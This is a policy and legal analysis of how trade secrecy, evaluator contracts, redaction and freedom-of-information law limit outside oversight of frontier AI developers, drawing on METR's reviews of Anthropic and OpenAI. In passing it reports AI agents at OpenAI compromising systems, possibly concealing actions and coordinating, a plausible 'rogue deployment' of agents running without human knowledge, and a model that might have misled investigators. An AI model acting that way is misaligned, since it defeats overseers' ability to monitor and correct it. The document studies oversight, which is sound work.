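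The auditor receives "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including the unredacted version of everything the developer publishes under the Act. The developer may make the auditor read the material on its premises, restrict note-taking and copying, and require confidentiality, but the Act does not allow it to withhold necessary material as a trade secret. The two sides could still argue about what is necessary.

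In Illinois, the auditor, a private firm chosen and paid by the developer, has a clearer right to the evidence than the attorney general has. The developer sends state officials a redacted copy of the audit report, and if they ask to see the report itself, the developer can redact it on the same grounds. The Act's public-records exemptions mention unredacted audit reports in the state's possession, but the audit provisions don't entitle the state to one.

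The audit also has a narrow purpose. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the section on frameworks and transparency, including whether it has followed its own framework and redacted only what the law permits. The auditor looks at practice as well as documents, but doesn't have to decide whether the framework is good enough or the model is safe.

### Whether the public interest should override a secret

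Hattingh objects that these redaction clauses protect trade secrets regardless of how much the public needs to know them. For example, if a developer invented an efficient safety test that any competitor could copy once it knew the basic idea, the developer could lawfully redact the whole description, and readers could not judge whether the test was any good. A developer may also redact information that only might be a trade secret, since nobody is likely to challenge the redaction.

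The proposed remedy would bar developers from using trade secrecy to withhold information the public needs to be reasonably informed about catastrophic risks and how the developer manages them. Developers could still redact that information for other reasons, such as public safety. They would also have to submit their redactions to the attorney general, who could contest them after hearing from the developer and considering other ways to convey the same information.

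Hattingh wants states to adopt the limit early because of *Monsanto*. If the law always lets developers keep their secrets, they may come to expect that it always will, and a state that later changed the law could have to compensate them. Judge Bea's opinion in the Oregon case, written a few weeks before Hattingh's article appeared, supports this reasoning. He considered the drugmakers' expectations unreasonable because Oregon's exception had existed for so long.

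Keller and Aplin (2026), in *Reconciling Trade Secrets and AI Public Transparency*, reply that public-interest exceptions are likely to be uncertain, too broad and ineffective. They prefer to involve third parties who act as stewards of the public interest. Their objection about uncertainty is fair, and Hattingh concedes that nobody can list in advance every fact that will matter for safety.

METR's review of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research shows how a third party can help. METR read the underlying measurements in confidence, so the public got its conclusion without seeing them. Under Hattingh's rule, officials would have had to decide whether the public needed those measurements.

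However, a legal limit on redaction applies to every developer, including those that would decline to have a steward. The two ideas are compatible, and a trusted reader would often be the best judge of whether a redaction hides something the public needs. For most secrets, requiring developers to show them to such a reader in confidence seems better than requiring publication, with publication required only when even a careful summary would mislead people about a serious danger.

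### Who decides in Europe

The European Union's Court of Justice ruled on who judges a claim of secrecy in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, in February 2025. A credit-scoring company had refused to explain the logic of an automated decision to the person it affected, saying the explanation would reveal trade secrets.

The Court held that trade secrecy could not justify automatically refusing a request for access. As Gauci explains in *Secrecy Without Oversight*, a supervisory authority or a court, rather than the company, must weigh the secret against the person's right of access in each case. Under California's redaction clause, by contrast, the developer's own judgment normally stands unless the state sues.

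The ruling rests on data-protection law, which gives people a right to information about automated decisions concerning them. The ruling doesn't give an AI auditor a right to a developer's files, and a private auditor is neither an authority nor a court. Its reasoning still suits AI oversight well, because someone has to look at a secret to decide whether the claim of secrecy is justified, and a company with an interest in the answer is a poor choice for that role.

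### What this means for an overseer

The takings cases give developers a serious argument against publishing genuine secrets, but only a weak one against showing them to an overseer. To prove that its datasets are trade secrets, xAI points out in its motion that its employees sign confidentiality terms and see only the data they need. An auditor could read the same data on similar terms, and xAI would keep the property and most of its value.

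A developer could still object that a compulsory audit violates its right to exclude others, but the auditor would not pass the secret to rivals, and the developer could keep excluding them. In *Monsanto*, by contrast, the agency proposed to use the data for competitors' benefit or make them public. Courts have decided few of these cases, so the outcome is uncertain, but an audit law modeled on Illinois's looks much safer than a law requiring publication. The Takings Clause is no obstacle to an audit that a developer accepts voluntarily, as xAI and five other companies did in the White House accord.

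Under *Monsanto*, the government may owe a developer compensation if it promises confidentiality and later publishes the developer's files. Such a promise makes it safer for developers to hand over files, but it could also make officials reluctant to warn the public. Musser advises legislators who may want to publish information later not to promise secrecy, but developers would probably share less with a supervisor that promised nothing. A better law would promise confidentiality and state from the start when the supervisor may publish a warning, so that no developer could reasonably expect more secrecy than the law promises.

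California's law does not require an outside audit, and Illinois's does not require one until 2028. Until then, what an auditor may see depends mainly on its contract with the developer.

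## Contracts between developers and evaluators

Developers rarely publish their contracts with evaluators, but METR describes the main terms of its own contracts in its reviews, and these terms vary widely. In October 2026, METR published a short review of Anthropic's safety claims under terms that let Anthropic veto publication. For a much deeper review in November, Anthropic could remove any non-public information, but METR could tell readers whether its findings depended on what was removed. Such terms affect how much readers can learn from an evaluation at least as much as the evaluator's skill does.

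### The main clauses

An evaluation contract has to settle at least eight matters. A developer can weaken the result through any of them, sometimes without meaning to.

| Clause | What the two sides have to settle | How it can weaken the result |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Which questions, models and dates the evaluator may examine | The dates leave out the training run in which a problem began |
| Access | Which models, files and staff the evaluator may use | The evaluator can read transcripts but can't test the model |
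| Duration | How long the evaluator has, and whether it may come back | The evaluator gets two days to read a million messages |
| Confidentiality | What the evaluator must keep secret, and from whom | The evaluator can't tell anyone outside the company about a danger |
| Review before publication | Whether the developer may only comment on a draft or must approve it | The developer withholds approval until the model has been on sale for months |
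| Redaction | What the developer may remove, and what the evaluator may disclose about it | The developer removes embarrassing facts because they are "non-public" |
| Exclusivity | Whether the evaluator may also work with rivals | Nobody can compare one company with another |
| Termination | Who may end the work early, and whether the public finds out | The developer withdraws when the findings look bad |

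Clauses on access, time and control of findings depend on one another. Full access is of little use if evaluators don't have time to read the files, and a long visit achieves little if the developer can delete their findings.

### Removing secrets and approving conclusions

A developer with a right of redaction can remove particular facts from a report, such as the size of a training run. With a right of approval, it can block the report or insist on a different conclusion. Developers have a good case for redaction, because a trade secret can survive confidential disclosure but not publication. Their case for approval is much weaker, because a conclusion such as "we think this model's safeguards are weak" doesn't reveal a training method that a rival could copy.

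A broad redaction clause can let a developer remove an evaluator's conclusions as well as the evidence for them. OpenAI could redact "any non-public information" from METR's work in August, and Anthropic could do the same in November. An evaluator's opinion of a secret model is non-public until the evaluator publishes it, so this wording could in principle cover that opinion. A better clause would list the kinds of information the developer may remove and exempt the evaluator's overall conclusions.

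Anthropic seems to have accepted that exemption for the METR staff now working in its offices. They can publish their conclusions without a veto, according to Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic can still require some redactions. The METR staff have almost the same access to internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*.

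A developer's right to approve reviews before publication distorts the public record even if each published review is honest. Suppose a developer arranges ten reviews and blocks the three most critical. The public sees only the seven more favourable ones, and all seven evaluators can truthfully write that the company changed nothing in their reviews.

### What the companies promised and what they asked for

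In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI said assessors should have "editorial independence". But both companies had privately sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to two unnamed people cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026).

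*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) summarises a story that Reuters published on 13 October. According to this summary, both companies wanted strict control until at least 5 October, but Anthropic's discussions with some evaluators seemed to have moved on by 8 October. Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October.

The companies' main fear was that embedded evaluators would carry secrets to rivals. The two sides discussed having company employees watch the evaluators and barring embedded evaluators from working at more than one developer at a time.

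Having an employee watch the evaluators would deter them from photographing a screen but wouldn't stop them from remembering what was on it. It could also make interviews less frank. METR held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff for its November assessment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). An engineer with doubts about a safeguard might not express them in front of a colleague assigned to watch. Logging which files the evaluators open would protect secrets and interfere less with the evaluation.

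A ban on simultaneous work for rival developers is more reasonable if it applies to individuals, because it would keep one person from learning a method at one developer while working for another. METR already restricts information about unreleased models to the researchers directly involved, who refer to the models by codenames (METR, 2026). A ban on whole organisations would do more harm. METR had staff at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, and in that period it also published two investigations that its staff had carried out at OpenAI. Such a ban might have forced METR to choose between the two companies, and few other organisations could have taken its place.

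Neither company's reply flatly contradicts the Reuters story. OpenAI said it did not want to approve whole reports. It usually removes confidential details, and evaluators can tell readers when it has made large cuts. Anthropic said the account did not fit all of its work with evaluators, because those it had worked with before choose their own methods, reach their own findings and decide what to publish. It reserves the power to check and approve reports from new firms until they know its models better.

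The exception for new firms gives developers a right of approval, and it could apply to a lot of future work. Anthropic and the five other companies that signed the White House accord must hire outside auditors by 31 December, and some of those auditors will probably be new to the companies that hire them. A developer can correct a new auditor's mistakes without that right by commenting on a draft, and if the two still disagree, it can publish a reply.

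Reuters had also seen a contract with much more generous terms. Stan says the developers already using that contract let evaluators publish confidential details without the company's consent. If so, those evaluators have more freedom than METR had in November.

Experts told Reuters they are concerned about evaluators' independence because Anthropic and OpenAI choose who examines them. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) also reports doubts about the field's independence. By Anthropic's own criteria, an evaluator should not hold equity in the company it evaluates or depend on it financially or operationally. Yet Anthropic is paying its first embedded evaluator, Accenture's AI business Faculty, and acknowledged when it announced the deal that such work should not be set up this way, according to the outlet Stan writes for.

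METR accepts no payment for its assessments. It relies on donations and announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. It does accept free use of the companies' models, and it cannot do its work without the companies' cooperation.

### Secrets that belong to someone else

A developer may have promised other companies to keep certain material confidential, such as licensed data, a supplier's design for a computing system, or customers' conversations in usage logs. Even a developer willing to share this material could breach a contract by doing so.

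Incident records can involve several companies. The transcripts that OpenAI showed its outside investigators in August concerned an attack on Hugging Face, and some of the activity passed through an environment that a customer had set up on Modal, a cloud-computing service. A developer sharing similar records might first have to remove another company's data or ask for permission.

Confidentiality agreements with other companies are a good reason to withhold particular passages for a while, but a poor reason to refuse an evaluation. Developers can get permission in advance by adding a sentence to their standard contracts that lets them show information to evaluators who must keep it confidential. Where an older contract forbids this, the developer can remove the other company's data and tell the evaluator what kind of material is missing, so that the evaluator can judge whether the gap matters.

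Evaluators may also learn facts that would move a share price. Reuters describes Anthropic and OpenAI as seeking trillion-dollar valuations in what could be major stock-market listings. An embedded evaluator might know about a serious incident, or a sudden jump in a model's abilities, weeks before investors do. US insider-trading law generally forbids people to trade on such information in breach of a duty of confidence, but a contract can also ban the evaluator's staff from owning or trading the developer's shares at all. Anthropic's rule against equity already does part of this, and METR promises to disclose any conflict of interest that it can't remove. The risk is manageable, because companies already share market-moving information with their lawyers, bankers and financial auditors on similar terms.

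### The terms of four METR reviews

Four METR reviews from 2026 show how these clauses work in practice. The *Frontier Risk Report* covered AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe METR's August visit to OpenAI with Redwood Research, another AI safety group, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) present the October review of Anthropic in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. In November, METR published its assessment of how much AI is accelerating Anthropic's research.

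| | Four companies (February–March) | OpenAI incident (August) | Anthropic, misalignment (October) | Anthropic, acceleration (November) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | One month | Six days on site | A light review of one document | Eleven weeks |
| Access | The best internal models, with raw chains of thought; private information on capabilities and monitoring | About 1,300 transcripts, a message-board archive and nine researchers | The internal version of one risk report | Internal data and about fifteen interviews |
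| Power to stop publication | None over the public report, but each company could quietly leave | No veto among the published terms | Veto | No veto among the published terms |
| Power to redact | Any non-public information about the company | Any non-public information beyond the agreed scope and terms | Any part of the review | Any non-public information |
| Effect of redaction | Nothing important beyond what the report notes | Nothing important beyond what the report notes | No redactions to the review | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

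### Four companies in one report

For the *Frontier Risk Report*, METR wrote a private report on each company. Each company then decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report using those facts and other evidence. The companies could not veto the public report. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments. METR considers this arrangement a meaningful improvement on earlier contracts, which required it to submit certain reports for approval.

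The companies could still avoid bad publicity by leaving. Until a company had approved any of its information for publication, it could withdraw for any reason, and METR would not reveal that it had taken part. Readers therefore can't tell whether a fifth company joined and then dropped out. METR could easily fix this by announcing the participants before the work begins.

METR acknowledges that its need for good relationships with developers affected its decision to offer the silent exit and its reluctance to dispute redactions. It left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant to its main assessment. It also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies' capabilities or safety.

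Leaving out weak claims is good practice in any report, but leaving out comparisons makes the report less useful to an insurer or a customer, who wants to know which of the four companies has the worst safeguards. The contract still allowed an uncomfortable conclusion about the industry as a whole. METR found it plausible that AI agents inside these companies could start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, although the agents could not have made it very hard to shut down.

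### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI and the three investigators agreed on their terms on 29 July 2026. The investigation would answer seven questions:

1. Which models were involved, and what were they for?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What were the agents' main actions, in order?
4. How did their reasoning develop?
5. Did they try to conceal what they did?
6. Did they work together, and how?
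7. Did the design of the test contribute to their behaviour?

OpenAI asked for the seventh question and set the period to be examined, from 26 June to 13 July. According to OpenAI's conference presentation, related incidents in training had begun in May, and the compromise of its systems continued after 13 July. The agreed period therefore excluded the earliest related incidents and the later part of the compromise. The investigators also agreed not to examine the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, or OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs.

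The original plan was for two days on site, but OpenAI invited the investigators back twice to look at more data. On the first two visits they worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third they received 1,196, chosen by a simple search for every agent that had used the main message board. Wijk and colleagues write that each return visit substantially deepened their understanding and led them to expand and revise the report. OpenAI deserves credit for inviting them back, but the investigators depended on its goodwill. A better contract would let an evaluator extend its visit if the first set of files proves incomplete.

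The investigators could not query the internal research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use the model either, so the restriction may have been unrelated to secrecy. The restriction still prevented the investigators from testing how the model would behave in other circumstances. They also had no direct access to OpenAI's systems and had to request data, so they needed to know what to ask for.

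The investigators took no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to analyse the transcripts. They had so little time and so many files that they had to rely heavily on its work, which ran to well over a thousand pages. The model had taken part in the incident, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. Using a rival company's model might have avoided that conflict, but it would have meant sending OpenAI's transcripts to the rival. With a longer visit, the investigators could have checked more by hand.

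OpenAI's redactions seem to have harmed the investigation less than the limits on scope and time did. The investigators saw raw chains of thought. OpenAI removed some context about how the main model was trained and used, citing intellectual property, and the investigators noted in the text where it had done so. OpenAI also commented on the draft, and the investigators changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. Readers can't tell whether, or how much, those changes softened the report. The investigators did not see OpenAI's own account before publication and had not agreed to check it.

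### Two reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic had a veto over the October review but made no redactions. METR made minor changes after the company commented but did not alter its conclusions. The review was fairly light because Jurkovic and colleagues relied only on Anthropic's internal risk report from August and did not have the access that METR's embedded team later received.

The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models low as of July, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After reading examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of its risk report, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

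That finding is strong evidence for letting outsiders read the full text. Leaving out the examples had made Anthropic look safer than it did to people who knew about them. Anthropic could have used its veto to keep the finding secret, and it deserves some credit for not doing so. The public still can't see the examples, so readers know to trust the monitoring less but don't know what went wrong with it.

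The November assessment took much more work. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, with the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time, and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

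METR could publish this conclusion freely, but not most of its best evidence. METR quotes Anthropic as saying the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

Some of the evidence became public. Using Anthropic's version of a common index of AI capabilities, METR estimated that scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR offered two explanations: the index may have understated the capabilities of Anthropic's earlier models, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

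The redactions matter more because the hidden evidence was ambiguous. METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to put it together. Another expert might have settled on a noticeably different number from the same data. Readers are even less able to check METR's guess that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

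Confidential access was still useful because it let METR compare the public and private versions of Anthropic's August estimate of its speed-up. According to Brinsa, Anthropic thought its private figure was more likely to be too high than too low, but METR thought that calling the speed-up roughly twofold would have told readers more than calling it less than twofold. Someone who had read only the public version could not have made that correction.

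### What readers can learn from a redaction statement

METR uses redaction statements to discourage developers from removing too much. METR drafts its report, and the developer identifies the non-public information it wants removed. The two sides then look for wording that describes a missing passage without revealing its contents. If METR thinks the report still omits something important without describing it, METR publishes a qualified statement to warn readers. This gives the developer a reason to agree to a fair description.

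The four-company report states that, except where the text notes otherwise, no company removed anything important to METR's conclusions. The statement in the November assessment is much more worrying, but METR added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know what kinds of evidence they are missing.

METR decides what counts as important, so a clean statement is less reassuring than it looks. In the four-company report, it allowed companies to remove "interesting pieces of color" that supported its main claims, without noting each removal. Twenty such cuts could change readers' impression of a company, even if any one of them might be harmless. The evaluator could reduce this problem by briefly listing every removal, as Lucas Sato of METR did in an online comment about an earlier evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5. His three-line list covered details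 of a checklist of assurances from the company, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report. None of these cuts had affected the conclusions.

The statement also covers only information that the evaluator has seen. If the OpenAI investigation had ended after the first visit, the investigators could honestly have published an equally clean statement about a much smaller set of transcripts, but they could not have told readers about the files they had never received.

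Developers can also leave evidence out of their own reports without any visible redaction, so readers might wrongly assume that nothing is missing. In 2025, Anthropic gave METR both the redacted and unredacted drafts of a risk report, and METR (2025) commented on the company's redactions. Anthropic's February 2026 report contained no specific redactions for METR to assess, but it relied substantially on private tests, internal monitoring and a staff survey, which Anthropic only summarised. METR did not examine whether Anthropic was right to leave out the underlying evidence (METR, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, 2026).

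In a personal essay, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), one of the OpenAI investigators, doubts that outsiders can yet "verify" much, because developers' safety claims are too vague to prove or disprove. Cotra argues that evaluators should instead produce evidence and publish as much of it as possible. Other developers could then copy safety methods that work, and scientists with no stake in the industry could debate what the results mean. Readers could also tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one, which is very hard to do from a verdict alone.

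Cotra accepts that evaluators will have to redact some intellectual property. A sensible contract would make it harder to redact evidence about safeguards and incidents than evidence about what speeds up research, even though both may be commercially sensitive. If Anthropic published how its monitoring failed, rivals could fix similar faults in their own systems, whereas publishing which uses of AI speed up its research most could help them build dangerous models sooner.

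### What fuller access would take

On 28 July, METR published a proposal setting out what it thinks outsiders need to investigate an AI system's behaviour thoroughly after an incident. The agreement with OpenAI, signed a day later, fell well short of this. It left out three of the proposal's topics: whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how the behaviour arose in training and could be corrected.

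Each omission corresponds to a kind of access the investigators lacked. They would have needed records of other incidents to look for a pattern, and they would have needed to run the model in new situations to find out whether the agents would do something worse. They would also have needed training data, rewards and earlier versions of the model to explain the behaviour, and these are among a developer's most valuable secrets. OpenAI had a stronger case for withholding the training material than for withholding a list of similar incidents.

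Critics of voluntary evaluation think limits like these are almost inevitable. Some experts told Reuters that without agreed standards and legislation, developers could dictate how others examine their systems. A reader commenting on METR's summary of the four-company report blamed the imbalance between the two sides: "The evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." The White House accord changes this only a little, because although the companies have now promised to hire an evaluator, one that asks for too much can still lose the work to a less demanding one.

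The investigators were more positive, calling the exercise an excellent precedent. Cotra thinks that a careful reader of the report can interpret the evidence about as well as its authors. That is a fair defence of how they handled the seven questions, but it doesn't address the objection that OpenAI agreed to only some of the questions worth asking.

METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes that routine assessments cover three areas: a developer's internal incidents and whether training may be suppressing signs of worse misalignment; whether AI agents inside the company could cause serious harm undetected; and how much AI is speeding up the company's work. All three require evidence from inside the company over a long period, so an embedded team is better placed to do this than visitors with a fixed list of files. However, more access won't make up for weak methods.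 Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, said that evaluators also need expertise and repeatable tests, according to EconoTimes.

Fuller access would also lead to more disputes over redaction, because an evaluator who sees more secrets will want to cite more of them. In the OpenAI investigation and the November assessment, the company had the final say over which non-public facts appeared. Developers and evaluators could instead send disputed passages to a neutral expert bound to secrecy, who would decide whether the likely harm of publication justified redacting them. This would be especially useful for evidence like Anthropic's monitoring examples, which changed the evaluator's opinion of the company's safety but remain unpublished.

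## Freedom-of-information laws: what happens once a government holds the file

A contract can bind a private evaluator to secrecy, but a government agency also has to obey freedom-of-information laws, which let outsiders request its records. This gives developers an extra reason to hesitate before showing files to officials. The law firm Jenner & Block (2022) advises companies that give information to the US government to consider whether competitors, the media or civic groups could obtain it through such requests.

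The US Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) covers federal agencies, not private evaluators, auditors or insurers, so it doesn't apply to most of the overseers that developers deal with. Nobody can use it to demand files from METR or from the auditors that six developers have promised to hire under the White House accord. It does cover the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is part of the Commerce Department, and would presumably cover a future federal supervisor.

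### How a request works

Anyone can make a FOIA request without giving a reason, and a company that wants to hide its interest can have a law firm ask on its behalf. A request usually goes through these steps:

1. The requester describes the records they want.
2. The agency has 20 working days to decide whether it will release them, though it can take longer in unusual circumstances.
3. The agency searches for the records and checks them against nine exemptions, which cover matters such as national security, confidential business information, internal deliberations and bank examinations. It must release any part that it can reasonably separate from the exempt material.
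4. If a company supplied the records and may want them kept secret, the agency asks for its objections.
5. If the agency refuses, the requester can appeal to the agency and then sue. The agency must justify its refusal in court, usually with a "Vaughn index", which describes each withheld record without revealing its contents.

Agencies often miss the deadline. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier*, the backlog of requests reached a record in the 2025 fiscal year, and the Department of Education took an average of 171 days to complete a simple request. These delays harm public accountability, but they also make FOIA a poor tool for industrial espionage, because a training method might be out of date by the time a rival received it.

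### What Exemption 4 protects

Exemption 4 is the exemption that matters most to developers. It covers trade secrets, as well as commercial or financial information that the agency obtained from a person and that is "privileged or confidential". FOIA doesn't define a trade secret, and FOIA Wiki's *Exemption 4* explains that courts have used two definitions. Since 1983, the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) has used a narrow one that requires a direct link to a production process. A training method would probably qualify, but most incident records would not, so their protection depends on whether they are confidential commercial information.

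Until 2019, courts mostly asked whether releasing information would cause its owner substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court abandoned that test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader*. A South Dakota newspaper had asked the Department of Agriculture how much money each shop received through the food-stamp programme. After a two-day trial, a district court found the likely competitive harm "speculative at best" and ruled for the newspaper. According to training slides from the Department of Justice, the Department of Agriculture decided not to appeal, so a grocers' trade association joined the case and appealed.

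The association won by six votes to three. The Court held that information is confidential at least where its owner "customarily and actually" treats it as private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. Justia's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019) notes that the government had long promised retailers this privacy to encourage them to join the programme. Justice Breyer, dissenting in part, would also have required the government to show that release would cause genuine harm to the owner's business.

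This test is much easier for a developer to meet than the definition of a trade secret in a lawsuit. A developer that keeps its incident records private, and gets a written promise of confidentiality before handing them over, has a good claim to Exemption 4 even if no rival could learn anything from them. The promise may not be essential, because the Justice Department reads the decision as not currently requiring one, according to Crowell & Moring, another law firm. A developer should still ask for one, because the Supreme Court left the question open.

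The information must still be commercial, and the D.C. Circuit said in 2023 that the commercial consequences of releasing information are not enough on their own to make it commercial. A record showing only that a model misbehaved might fail this requirement.

The agency must also have obtained the information "from a person", and the results of government tests may not qualify. If federal scientists test an unreleased model and find that it can break into a power company's network, they have produced that result themselves. Courts have refused to treat information the government generates as "obtained from a person", although they protect government documents that repeat what a company supplied. A court could rule either way on test scores that reveal something about a secret model. The national security exemption might cover the most dangerous results, but an embarrassing score on a routine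 test would have less protection.

Congress also changed the law in 2016 so that an agency may withhold a record only if it reasonably foresees that disclosure would harm an interest the exemption protects, or if another law forbids disclosure. Some courts applying this rule to Exemption 4 have asked for evidence that disclosure would harm the company's business, which restores part of the test that *Argus Leader* removed. A developer should therefore explain in writing how disclosing each file would harm its business, rather than stamping every page "confidential".

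### The nuclear industry's safety reports

The closest precedent for confidential AI incident records comes from nuclear power. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which collected candid reports about safety problems at their plants. The institute voluntarily gave copies to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, on condition that the commission would not release them without the institute's consent. A campaign group, the Critical Mass Energy Project, requested the reports under FOIA.

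In *Critical Mass v. NRC* (1992), the full D.C. Circuit let the Nuclear Regulatory Commission keep reports on nuclear plant safety secret. It held that information supplied voluntarily is confidential if the supplier would not customarily release it to the public. Earlier in the case, the court had accepted that the reports were commercial, partly because news of safety problems could affect the utilities' business.

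The campaigners made the strong objection that the commission could have ordered the utilities to hand over the reports, in which case a stricter test would have applied. They feared that agencies and companies would conspire to keep information from the public by calling its submission voluntary. The court replied that FOIA doesn't oblige agencies to use their powers in the way that makes the most information public.

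*Argus Leader* made the distinction between voluntary and compelled submissions much less important by giving compelled submissions similar protection. *Critical Mass* still helps a developer that volunteers information without a promise of confidentiality, because its 1992 test doesn't require one. However, *Critical Mass* binds only courts in Washington, D.C., and requesters can often sue in their home district instead.

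The case also undermines the argument for refusing to share. Nuclear operators voluntarily gave their regulator frank accounts of their mistakes, and those accounts stayed secret even when campaigners sued. Developers showing new models to federal agencies under the June 2026 presidential order are in a similar position, since that scheme is also voluntary.

### How a developer can stop a release

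Exemptions allow an agency to withhold records but don't by themselves require it to. The main legal barrier to voluntary release is the Trade Secrets Act, a criminal statute separate from the Defend Trade Secrets Act. A federal employee who discloses confidential business information without legal authority can face a fine, up to a year in prison and dismissal. The D.C. Circuit treats the statute as covering at least everything in Exemption 4, so an agency normally can't release that material just because it thinks publication would be useful.

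The developer can also sue to block a release, in what lawyers call a "reverse-FOIA" suit. In *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979), Chrysler tried to stop the government from releasing data on its employment of women and minorities, which the company had supplied as a federal contractor. The Supreme Court held that neither FOIA nor the Trade Secrets Act gave Chrysler a right to sue. But Chrysler could ask a court to review the agency's decision under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on challenging federal agencies, and a release that violated the Trade Secrets Act would be unlawful.

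Since 1987, an executive order has generally required agencies to warn companies before releasing information that could cause them substantial competitive harm. A developer that receives the warning can object and, if the agency disagrees, sue before the information is released. This process protects the developer when an official wrongly thinks a file is harmless, but not when someone releases the wrong file by mistake.

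### When the evaluator keeps the file

Suppose a federal agency pays an outside evaluator to examine a developer's training records. The evaluator keeps the records on its own servers and sends the agency only a report. The report is plainly an agency record, so people can request it. Whether the training records are also agency records depends largely on *Forsham v. Harris* (1980).

That case concerned a large study of diabetes drugs by university researchers, funded by federal grants. The results suggested that one common drug increased deaths from heart disease, and a group of doctors who doubted this wanted the raw data. The grants gave the government a right to obtain the data, but it had never exercised that right. The Supreme Court held that paying for the research and supervising it did not make the data agency records, because data become agency records only once an agency has created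 or obtained them.

Later law narrowed the gap that *Forsham* left. In *Burka v. HHS* (1996), the D.C. Circuit treated survey data on a contractor's tapes as agency records because the health department had commissioned the data, relied on them and planned to take possession of them. In 2007, Congress extended FOIA to records that a contractor stores for an agency as part of managing the agency's records. These rules would probably apply to an AI evaluation as follows.

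| Arrangement | Can a requester ask the agency for the file? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluator has a grant, keeps the developer's file and sends only its conclusions | No, only for the conclusions | The agency never obtained the file |
| The agency has a right to the file but never uses it | Probably not | A right to obtain a record is not enough under *Forsham* |
| Officials log in to the evaluator's server and rely on the file | Uncertain | They have used the file, but may not control it |
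| The agency directs the tests and owns the results | Probably, for the results | The agency controls them, as in *Burka* |
| The agency gets the file from the developer and pays the evaluator to store it | Yes | The evaluator is managing the agency's records |
| The evaluator emails the agency a copy | Yes, for the copy | The agency has obtained it |

Even where the answer is yes, Exemption 4 may still protect the contents. A separate rule lets requesters obtain some research data from grant recipients when an agency has relied on the recipients' published findings to make binding rules. It excludes trade secrets and confidential commercial information.

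A contract can make the position clearer by stating that the evaluator holds the developer's files on its own behalf, will return them to the developer and will deliver only an agreed report. But the Trade Secrets Act generally doesn't cover a contractor's staff, so the contract has to provide its own penalties for leaks. The agency also can't check the evaluator's conclusions against files it doesn't have. That may be acceptable for a research project, but a supervisor deciding whether to stop a release should see the evidence.

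### What California and Illinois exempt

States have their own public-records laws. California's SB 53 and Illinois's AI safety act both exempt whole categories of documents from disclosure under those laws, so officials don't have to decide whether each page contains a business secret.

| Document held by the state | California | Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| A developer's report of a critical safety incident | Exempt | Exempt |
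| A summary of catastrophic risks from using models inside the company | Exempt | Exempt |
| A report from an employee who handles safety risks | Exempt | Exempt |
| An unredacted audit report | The law requires no audit | Exempt |
| An auditor's notes and working papers | The law requires no audit | Exempt |
| Other letters and files that a developer sends to officials | Not listed | Not listed |

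California's stated reason for the exemptions is that releasing these reports could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. The exemptions don't depend on commercial value, so they also cover reports that are merely embarrassing. Withholding those reports is a real loss to the public, but it removes a good reason for developers to report as little as possible.

The last row of the table shows the main gap. If an official asks a follow-up question about an incident and the developer replies with training data, the reply may not count as part of the incident report. The developer would have to rely on more general exemptions for trade secrets or investigations. It could reduce the uncertainty by marking the reply as an amendment to its report, which both laws allow. Illinois also requires large developers to file annual disclosure statements from 2027. These statements,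 which include office addresses and, for privately held companies, major owners, are not on its list of exempt records.

Both states also let officials forward incident reports to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies and the federal government, after they "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security. A copy held by a federal agency is subject to FOIA. The state exemption does not apply there, so the developer would probably have to rely on Exemption 4. California's exemption refers only to the Public Records Act, but a separate law governs the legislature's own records.

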